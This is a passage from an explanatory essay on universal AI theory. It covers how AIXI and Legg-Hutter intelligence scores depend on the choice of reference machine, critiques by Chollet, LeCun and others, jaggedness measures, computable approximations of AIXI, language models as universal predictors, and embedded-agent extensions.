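They warn that a hard limit would invalidate many of the guarantees that put universal AI at the top of the scale. The two-door example from the previous section shows why. AIXI goes left there because environment A outweighs environment B. If only B counts, because only B interests people, AIXI scores zero and an agent that always goes right gets full marks. The best agent for the shorter list starts out certain that it will never face an environment outside the list.

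If that certainty is wrong, the predictor may go on making mistakes for ever. For deterministic rules, the limit on mistakes from the previous section is log₂(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true rule. Cutting that weight a thousandfold adds only about ten mistakes to the limit, but cutting it to zero removes the limit. Whoever draws up a hard list therefore has to foresee every task that people will come to care about, and a list from 1900 would have left out writing software.

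Soft reweighting avoids this, and Genewein and colleagues point out that it can be done by choosing a different reference machine. As a practical substitute, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a large model on it. This gives more weight to whatever people record most often, because the model trains on more examples of it.

The authors use the score only as a formal basis for thinking about what happens as the class of relevant tasks grows, not as a literal measure. The progression from AGI through ASI to universal AI is therefore less strict than it looks. AGI and ASI are defined by performance on human tasks, while universal AI is defined by performance on computable tasks, and nobody has shown that doing better on the first set always means doing better on the second.

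### How the weights depend on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess program may take pages in one language but only a few characters in another that has a built-in command for playing chess. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine in the same way. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs using an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length. If the interpreter is c bits long, changing machines lengthens no description by more than c bits, so no task's weight falls by more than a factor of 2^c. But even a 100-bit interpreter allows a weight to fall by a factor of about 10^30.

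The earlier example had three environments, A, B and C, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Suppose another machine gives them weights of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Agent | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Specialist in B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Generalist, earning 0.5 everywhere | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Perfect agent | 0.875 | 0.875 |

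The specialist in A falls from above the generalist to far below it, and the specialist in B takes its place, although no agent has changed its behaviour. No weight has changed by more than a factor of four, which requires only a two-bit difference in program length. The generalist stays at 0.4375 because it earns the same reward in every environment.

No agent can perform that evenly across all computable environments. As the previous section explained, for any policy, some environment rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes everything else. So if two agents ever earn different rewards, each beats the other in some environment, and either one will rank higher under a machine that gives enough weight to the right environment.

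This is awkward because the standard practice in algorithmic information theory, the study of program lengths, is to rely only on results that do not depend on the machine, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026). A ranking of two agents by their Legg-Hutter scores always depends on the machine.

### What a bad reference machine can do

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice of universal Turing machine can make AIXI behave absurdly. One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy, even one that always does nothing. It gives half the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but provides no further reward once the agent departs from it. It gives a much smaller share to the ordinary mixture of environments.

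Suppose these weights are 0.5 and 0.05. AIXI then gives the punishing environment a probability of about 91 per cent and the ordinary mixture about 9 per cent. If it expects a reward of 0.3 from doing nothing, it has no reason to try anything else, because even a perfect reward of 1 in the ordinary mixture would be worth only 0.09 on average. It also never finds out that it is wrong, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as it does nothing, so the 91 per cent never changes.

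AIXI abandons the policy only if the policy's prospects become very poor. When predicting digits, for instance, it may stick to a policy that gets every third digit right, although tossing a coin would get half right. With several levers to choose from, it may keep pulling any lever that gives some reward.

Their indifference prior applies to an agent that has two possible actions and cares only about its first m steps. The prior is defined using a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, and each bit that equals 1 reverses the agent's action at the corresponding step. All combinations of these bits carry equal weight, so each action is as likely to be reversed as not. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior", which stops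 a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

These constructions also affect the scale itself. If the scale is fixed, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. If AIXI is fixed, someone can choose a scale that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment that gives the lowest reward for ever after AIXI's first action and the highest reward for ever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the highest possible value if the scale is defined with a suitable universal machine.

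Leike and Hutter also proved that on any machine, ordinary computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. An agent only needs a table of what AIXI would do in the early rounds. If each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before, everything after round 90 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total, so a table for 90 rounds brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI. With two possible observations per round, the table would need about 10^27 entries, and filling it in would require working out AIXI's choices. Even so, the result means that an agent can score just below the maximum without being able to learn.

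AIXI still comes top of any scale that uses its own reference machine. There are infinitely many such scales, each with a different AIXI at the top. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which seems right.

### How far experience corrects a bad start

A common reply is that starting assumptions stop mattering as evidence accumulates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this reply, but adds that initial beliefs matter in practice and that people should choose them sensibly.

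The reply works well for pure prediction. If the interpreter between two machines is 100 bits long, switching machines adds about 100 to the maximum number of mistakes the predictor can make, however many predictions it makes. This guarantee is of little use to someone who needs good predictions within the first 100 attempts.

Experience corrects only the beliefs that an acting agent tests, and a dogmatic AIXI does not test the belief that matters. Leike and Hutter note some exceptions. In one class of environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that plans further and further ahead eventually acts optimally. An agent that looks only one step ahead also succeeds at predicting digits, because it ignores the distant future when choosing. Adding deliberate exploration removes the dependence on the machine in the long run, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can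 satisfy it by walking into an inescapable trap, where whatever it does is the best it can do.

The examiner's weights stay fixed however much the agent learns. An examiner could update them on data about our world before testing the agent, which would favour environments that resemble our world. But a rigged environment that fits the data as well as an ordinary one would keep the same weight relative to the ordinary one.

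### The search for a natural machine

The other reply is that the machines in these proofs are perverse. Leike and Hutter themselves say that people should consider them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine by averaging over all of them. His method resembles a random walk from machine to machine, favouring those that the current machine can imitate with a short program. If each machine's share of visits settled to a fixed value, machines visited more often would count for more in the average. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable shares exist.

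One could instead require that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. This excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because the bound on its interpreter grows with the number of steps the agent cares about. The requirement is much less effective at excluding dogmatic machines. If AIXI abandons the policy only when the policy's expected reward falls below 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one mainly needs a description of itself and of the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. The test also needs an ordinary machine for comparison, so someone must still choose one.

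A third idea, which Leike and Hutter credit to Legg and Joel Veness, is to choose a symmetric prior, so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to do this is to pair every environment with a twin of equal weight in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that does nothing, then also scores 1/2 and can no longer rank near the top. The ranking of agents that respond to rewards can still change, because a rigged environment can base later punishments on an early reward.

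The theorems prove that bad machines exist, but none of this shows that familiar machines produce absurd scores. An examiner who published a simple machine in advance would have a definite scale. The choice of machine would still be a convention, and another simple machine might rank two similar agents in the opposite order. Genewein and colleagues accept that this choice, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may matter in practice.

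### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Even if people agree on a machine, they still have to justify giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions based on incomplete data, see no serious basis for this weighting. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it very differently, and that nobody has given a good reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as in atoms that form galaxies and people who form nations.

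Recent American election polls, an example from their own field, commonly have response rates below 2 per cent. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people contacted respond and 60 per cent of those support a candidate. These supporters are 1.2 per cent of everyone contacted, so support in the whole group could be anywhere from 1.2 to 99.2 per cent. Contacting more people at the same response rate does not narrow the range. The shortest hypothesis is probably that the 98 per cent who did not respond resemble those who did, but being short is not evidence that it is true.

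Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is fixed, so the charge of vagueness applies only to the choice of machine. Dominitz and Manski also criticise the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to pick one simple hypothesis. That criticism does not apply to the universal prior, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data.

A mathematical reply is that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length, and infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero, so very complex environments must eventually get less weight. This is true, but it does not explain why the weight should halve with every bit, or why a 20-bit environment should count for more than a 200-bit one.

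Dominitz and Manski also quote Tom Sterkenburg's 2025 defence of Occam's razor, which does not assume that the truth is simple. He argued from learning theory that preferring simple hypotheses is a good means of learning. That may justify a learner in trying simple hypotheses first, but it does not justify giving more credit for success in simple environments when scoring the learner.

Doing without weights does not solve the problem either. Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, which first eliminates any option that is not Pareto optimal. Every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so this step eliminates none. Judging agents by their worst result then ties them all at zero, because one environment never gives any reward. A scale needs weights, and if they are not based on simplicity, they have to be based on what people care about.

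### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that measuring skill fails to measure intelligence however the tasks are weighted, because developers can give a system any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things instead, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the intelligence of its programmers. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise.

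Suppose two programs reach 90 per cent on a new kind of puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. A test of final skill gives them the same score, but by Chollet's standard the first is far more intelligent.

The Legg-Hutter score partly meets this objection, because an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, and because nobody can build in the answers to infinitely many environments. But built-in answers to finitely many can be enough for a high score. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments would hold 99.9 per cent of the total, and an agent with ready-made solutions to those ten could score almost perfectly if it could tell them apart. On any reference machine, some finite set of environments holds 99.9 per cent of the total weight, though that set may be enormous.

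Chollet's objection has less force for ASI. A hospital that wants a cure does not care whether the machine's skill came from talent or from a vast training budget, and Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the task is the goal. Learning matters to the definition of ASI mainly because "virtually all tasks" includes tasks that nobody has trained the machine for. His measure also shares the earlier problem, because it draws on algorithmic information theory and so on program lengths.

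### Bennett's attempt at an objective measure

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) regards the dependence on a reference machine as a sign of a deeper mistake. He compares the idea of an intelligent program with Descartes's idea of a mind separate from the body. A program's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about the program alone is subjective. He proposes treating the agent as part of its environment rather than judging a program separately.

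Bennett uses what he calls weakness instead of simplicity. If two policies give the correct outputs for the examples so far, he prefers the one that rules out less. A policy compatible with 500 possible statements about the world is weaker than one compatible with 20, even if it takes longer to write down. He assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because otherwise the environment would favour some goals over others. Under that assumption, the weakest correct policy is the most likely to work on a new task.

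This removes program length but still requires other choices. The number of compatible statements depends on the vocabulary available for describing the world, which in Bennett's theory comes from the system's physical make-up. The effect of treating all tasks as equally likely also depends on how they are divided up, just as medicine can be counted as one domain or forty.

Bennett gives an upper bound that covers every vocabulary, but acknowledges that no real system can reach it because real systems have finite vocabularies. He concludes that AGI will be safer and more limited than others have theorised. The bound gives little support for this conclusion, since a machine could fall far short of the bound and still outperform every human organisation.

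### Whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025 the dispute over task ranges became a public quarrel. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said that people only seem general to themselves, and that they are terrible at chess because their brains cannot hold enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

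Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he claimed that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines and could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had used brains that evolved for hunting and gathering to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

LeCun and three co-authors reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people with limited time and memory can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. People feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, and a program that beats him is not hard to write.

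This seems right as a description of people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that human competence reflects a narrow range of tasks set by ecology and culture. But Hassabis and LeCun can both be correct, because Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has. ASI has to work with limited resources, so LeCun's sense is the relevant one for judging a system.

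Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg-Hutter definition as unfeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem implies that no learning method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. For example, if every sequence of ones and zeros is equally likely, then after three ones the next digit is a 1 half the time, and no method can do better than guess. The Legg-Hutter score, however, gives simpler problems more weight. With the weights in the previous section's example, the probability of a fourth 1 was 89 per cent. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that achieves the highest possible score, and AIXI is such an agent.

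They also argue that an agent that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if every task needed its own preparation, but a learning agent needs to prepare only for the tasks it meets, and can reuse what they have in common. The authors are right, though, that training a model on one task sometimes makes it worse at another.

They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns. The tasks an SAI must be able to learn are similar in range to those an ASI must be able to do. They leave "useful" undefined and say that the choice of what counts as useful is largely separate from their argument. That choice is central to a definition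 of superintelligence, however, because it decides which of the infinitely many non-human tasks count.

They also write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This is sound engineering advice, but it is not an objection to ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it. A protein specialist, a laundry specialist and a program that sends each job to the right one can together count as one system, much as a company does.

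### How many failures "virtually all" allows

Real AI systems are better at some tasks than others. Genewein and colleagues say that AI can already produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and find nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They also say that today's models have clear limitations in learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

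In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which is the typical spread of human scores. They then limit the result to a range, such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme score cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these limited results across tasks.

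| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

In this illustration, the later model is better at both tasks. It is also less jagged, because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. Two tasks are far too few to describe a whole system, and the figures are meant only to show the method.

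The index cannot show whether a system is an ASI. A system that was equally bad at every task would score a perfect 0. A system that reaches the cap of 3 on 99 tasks and scores −3 on the hundredth has an index of about 0.6. A system that scores 1 on half the tasks and 3 on the rest has a worse index of 1, although it beats the human average on every task.

Whether a system can do "virtually all" tasks depends on its weakest results, so the more useful idea in the paper is the floor, the level of ability that a system reaches on all tasks, even if it has spikes of higher ability on some. But finding the floor requires a list of tasks, and the lists in use differ greatly in length. Morris and colleagues mention psychological frameworks with ten to twenty broad abilities, an American list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills. If "virtually all" means 99 per cent,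 a system could fail at two of the work activities or about 140 of the skills and still qualify, but it could not fail at any of the broad abilities.

Large projects need many abilities at once, so a small share of failures can seriously harm them. Suppose a project needs 20 different skills, chosen independently from the list, and the system has to work without help.

| Share of skills the system has | Chance that it has all 20 |
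|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent |

At 95 per cent, the system would lack something it needed in nearly two projects out of three. Gaps are less serious if the system can work around them. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper that scores models on ten cognitive domains, calls such workarounds "capability contortions", gives the example of models looking up documents to make up for weak memory, and warns that they create a brittle illusion of generality. The definition of ASI concerns results, so the warning applies to ASI only if the workaround fails on some of the tasks.

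Uneven abilities are a bigger disadvantage for an AI when it is compared with an organisation than with an individual. A company that lacks a skill can hire someone who has it, so a large group of experts has fewer gaps than any of its members. A million copies of one model all have the same gaps. The index also uses the human standard deviation, which has no measured equivalent for organisations because nobody has comparable results from a sample of 30,000-person groups.

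Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. The year or so that Genewein and colleagues give the machine for each problem would then matter a great deal, because a machine that lacked a skill in January could learn it by March, finish the project by December and still meet the standard.

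## Using AIXI as the upper limit

Forecasters usually picture ASI by extrapolating from present systems. Genewein and colleagues warn that it may turn out very different, and they use universal AI to reason down from the theoretical upper limit. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so no ASI of any design can score higher. They compare the theory with thermodynamics, which does not by itself explain how to build an engine but does limit how efficient one can be. For example, an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work.

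### Learning from the same data

The limit is clearest for learning. No predictor given the same observations has a smaller total error than Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that makes predictions, when the error is averaged over all computable environments weighted by the universal prior. Even a machine that thought a million times as fast as a research institute could not, on average, learn more from the institute's data than Solomonoff induction would.

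In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a version that holds for each set of data separately. They measure error in bits. A prediction that gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 has an error of one bit, and one that gave it 1/8 has an error of three. Their universal predictor starts with everything the learner already has access to, such as a copy of the web. They prove that a rival can beat it by at most the number of bits of information the rival's code contains about the data beyond that starting information, plus a constant that depends on the reference machine.

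Suppose the universal predictor loses 300 bits on a season of football results and another predictor loses only 100. Ignoring the constant, the second predictor's code must already have contained at least 200 bits of information about those results, as it would if someone had written some of the scores into it. A short program cannot produce this information by calculation.

### What the limit leaves out

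The definition of AIXI ignores the time and energy that computation takes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Sixty cities allow about 7 × 10^79 routes, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that knows the distances and has unlimited computing power compares every route before giving its first answer, which Hutter calls "unacceptable from a performance perspective". A delivery company finds a nearly shortest route within seconds, using little electricity, but the theory's measure of intelligence includes neither speed nor energy use.

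AIXI still has to wait for experiments to finish, as human researchers do. In the theory, the weeks that a cell culture takes to grow count only as rounds of interaction, and laboratory costs are not included.

The limit is therefore loosest for work that consists mostly of thinking. A mathematician needs no new observations to prove a theorem, and an agent with unlimited computing power could go through all possible proofs in order of length. Knowing that no ASI can do better than this has no practical use. In a field that depends on slow experiments, AIXI might be only somewhat better than a well-run laboratory, because both would spend most of their time waiting for results.

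### Comparing AIXI with a trained model

A newly started AIXI would translate Finnish worse than a chatbot, since it has never seen any language. This is consistent with treating AIXI as the upper limit, because the chatbot has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

Genewein and colleagues therefore compare AIXI either with a training method, meaning a network's architecture and the procedure that adjusts it, or with a finished model whose training data AIXI has seen first. In the first comparison, both sides start with nothing, and their scores accumulate over their whole lifetimes, including the early period when they know very little.

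The theory gives a much stronger guarantee when AIXI has the training data. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains up to 8 trillion bits, and without the data AIXI might fall behind by that much before it caught up. With the data, AIXI can in effect train the model itself, because one of its hypotheses is that the world behaves as the trained model predicts, and describing that hypothesis takes only the training program. If the program is 100 kilobytes long and training involves no randomness, AIXI can fall behind by at most about 800,000 bits, which is less than a millionth of a bit per prediction over a trillion predictions.

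Ebtekar and colleagues allow AIXI's starting information to be the model's weights instead of its training data. AIXI would then start with the same information as the model, without anything that training had discarded.

### How much room there is above human organisations

An upper limit would be most useful if it showed how far human organisations fall below it. The Legg-Hutter score cannot show this because it gives almost no weight to tasks that interest humans.

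Tasks have to be considered one at a time, and the upper limit for a single task is an agent that already knows the environment, not AIXI. In pure prediction, AIXI comes close to this limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a bound for Solomonoff induction. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a multiple of √E. For example, if a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the informed predictor makes about 200 mistakes in 1,000 tosses. Solomonoff induction makes at most some multiple of about 14 more, and the multiple depends on how complex the true rule is.

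People know the best possible result for some tasks and already achieve it, but for other tasks they don't know what the best result is or how far they are from it.

| Task | Best possible result | How close people are |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Never losing | Already there |
| Guessing a fair coin | Right half the time | Already there |
| Chess | Unknown, though a complete search would find it | With engines, probably close, since nearly all top correspondence games are draws |
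| Designing a cancer drug | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row resembles most of what large organisations do, and AIXI doesn't help there, because nobody can calculate how well it would do. The evidence that human performance is below the upper limit comes instead from machines that outperform people. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can become infinite in finite time. Human mathematicians had not settled that question, so they were evidently below the limit, but the proof doesn't show how far below.

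### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks what the existence of a best agent means for Good's intelligence explosion. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, intelligence could not explode however fast the players thought, because nobody can improve on perfect play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but the search it requires is far beyond existing computers, so players in a world of chess could keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world is like chess, with AIXI as the perfect player.

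A score that cannot exceed 1 rules out an explosion, in the sense of growth without limit, only on that scale, because the score can be rescaled. If I is a chess program's intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, then 1/(1 − I) ranks programs in the same order and has no upper limit. As I goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the rescaled value goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5.

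Chess players already use a scale with no upper limit. Under the usual rating formula, a player who takes 90 per cent of the points from an opponent is about 382 rating points stronger. The gap is about 798 rating points at 99 per cent and about 1,200 at 99.9 per cent. Whether intelligence has a ceiling therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The practical question is how much an extra thousandth of the score achieves. Hutter allows that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives.

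Hutter also considers the possibility that people are already close to the upper limit of intelligence. Behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the person's real goals, so perhaps people are nearly optimal at getting what they want. Hutter doubts this but cannot rule it out. He argues that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that there is no good reason to think the series ends with us. This extrapolation is plausible for individuals but weaker for organisations, which already surpass any individual to some extent.

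Even if AIXI is far above us, progress may stop long before reaching it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises the tacit assumption that an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence. An explosion could stop at a much lower level, and two explosions might stop at different levels. The existence of AIXI therefore does not support forecasts that model a future ASI as a perfect reasoner.

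### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI is not computable because it needs a universal predictor, one that can learn to predict every computable sequence of ones and zeros, and no program can do this. For any program that predicts such sequences, someone could write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The second program's output is a computable sequence, but the first program gets every digit of it wrong.

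The obstacle in practice is that some programs run for a very long time before producing any output, and there is no general way to tell whether they will produce any. Suppose a 10-bit program predicts a 1, while a 5-bit program has run for a year without any output. If the 5-bit program never finishes, the probability of a 1 is 100 per cent. If it outputs a 0, it outweighs the 10-bit program by 32 to 1, and the probability of a 1 drops to 3 per cent.

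A computer might still converge on the right answer. Mathematicians call a quantity limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converge on it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI's next action as approximable in this way. Leike and Hutter later found that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit computable, for two reasons. Two actions may have exactly the same value, which no finite calculation can confirm, and the usual definition of value for an endless future depends on the environment surviving for ever. They avoid the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and the second by defining value one round at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable, and its expected reward can be made as close to the maximum as desired.

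### Two computable versions

Hutter's 2000 paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes his own computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most time t per round. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. Before starting, AIXItl searches all mathematical proofs up to some length and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate their reward. In each round, it runs all of these programs and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

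A round takes time proportional to 2^l × t, and the search for proofs of length p takes time proportional to p² × 2^p. Useful programs are much longer than 100 bits, but even if l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, there are about 10^30 programs. If each ran for one second, and a computer could run a billion billion at once, choosing a single action would take about 40,000 years.

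Hutter also considered a simpler time-limited agent that plans by brute force. He noted that in chess it would beat any brute-force player that had 2^l times less computing time. This guarantee means little, because a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is very poor at chess, and real programs are strong because they use clever shortcuts.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) describes an agent that approximates AIXI. The agent considers only rules that predict the next bit from the most recent bits, rather than all programs. If a rule can use up to five previous bits, there are 458,330 ways to decide which of them matter in which circumstances. A method called context-tree weighting averages over all of these, giving more weight to the simpler ones, and updates only six entries for each new bit. The agent plans by simulating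 a sample of possible futures, with most of its effort going to the promising ones.

The same agent learned several small games and puzzles by trial and error, without knowing the rules. It played noughts and crosses and a three-card form of poker nearly perfectly, and found its way through simple mazes. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to avoid ghosts but not to chase them after a power pill made them vulnerable. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same agent, describes it as the first practical agent built from the theory and suggests that it largely preserves AIXI's generality. The second claim seems too strong, because a rule that looks back a fixed number of bits cannot use anything earlier.

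### Pretrained models as universal predictors

Large language models may be a better approximation, although their developers did not set out to build one. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in vast amounts of text. The three hypotheses from the earlier section on scoring, weighted 8:4:1, help illustrate the argument that this leads towards Solomonoff induction.

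Suppose a network trains on 13 million sequences, of which 8 million are all ones, 4 million alternate between 1 and 0, and 1 million repeat the block 1, 1, 1, 0. All of them start with a 1, and 9 million continue with another 1. To minimise its prediction error, the network has to give a second 1 a probability of 9/13, or 69 per cent, as Solomonoff induction does. It never has to calculate a program's length, because the weights come from how often each kind of sequence occurs in the training data.

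Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated such data on a large scale in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by running random programs on a universal machine. A short program is more likely than a long one to come up at random, so the frequencies in the data follow the universal prior. They proved that training on this data converges to Solomonoff induction. Larger networks did better, and training on the data also helped large transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with other tasks.

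*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and others, 2026) extends the argument to ordinary pretraining. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it in the DeepMind report, training a huge predictor on internet text is a limited form of universal compression that improves with scale. Other work suggests that prediction can provide most of AIXI's abilities, which would leave only some planning to add. Genewein and colleagues conclude in the report that the current approach to AI might reach ASI without meeting any fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they describe the argument as neither complete nor conclusive.

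Good prediction does not show that a model weights programs as Solomonoff induction does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any good predictor exploits statistical regularities, so low error is necessary for universal induction but not sufficient. A model might predict "pepper" after "salt and" without having anything like a list of programs.

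The networks also performed worse outside their training conditions. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) notes that Grau-Moya's transformers were often the best of the networks on sequences no longer than those in training, but often the worst on longer ones. The cause may have been how the transformers encoded positions in a sequence, which would be fixable.

Ebtekar and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of training data but give different results on other inputs, so even perfect training data cannot explain why a network does well on new inputs. The network must already be biased towards some rules, and there are signs that these are the simple ones. For example, a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could compute. We don't know whether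 this bias extends to short programs in general. They still think that the leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, and their evidence makes this a reasonable hypothesis but does not establish it.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not in the game. A robot built on this theory might see no special harm in melting down its own processor for the copper, because the theory assumes that nothing in the environment can change the rule it uses to choose actions.

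AIXI also has no hypothesis that describes a world containing another AIXI, because its hypotheses are all computable in a broad sense and AIXI is not. This is a serious gap in a theory of ASI, since an ASI may consist of millions of nearly identical copies that need to predict one another.

The most direct fix is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of the history it is trying to explain. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where each action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward is the same digit. Ordinary AIXI learns this pattern quickly. If it gives the pattern a starting weight of 1/1,000, it can assign the correct reward a probability of one half or less at most nine times. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's total prediction error grows for ever.

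This result is limited because it requires an adversary to choose the actions, and the sequence is not computable. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that joint AIXI does learn environments that involve no chance if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. It is an open question whether the same is true of environments that involve chance.

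They regard another approach, reflective AIXI, as neatly solving these problems. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program uses the same device. The oracle answers at random when two outputs are equally likely, which avoids a paradox when a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent.

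Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that one reflective oracle is limit computable, though none is computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result from oracles that use only ones and zeros to oracles that use any finite set of symbols. A computer could therefore approximate reflective AIXI, given unlimited time.

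Alexander Meulemans and colleagues developed this approach into a full theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent considers whole universes that contain it, and it predicts both its own actions and what it will observe. With a reflective oracle, these universes can include other agents of the same kind. This answers Wyeth and Hutter's objection, which depends on the agent being unable to represent its own behaviour. Because this agent can, its actions no longer have to be treated as the work of an adversary.

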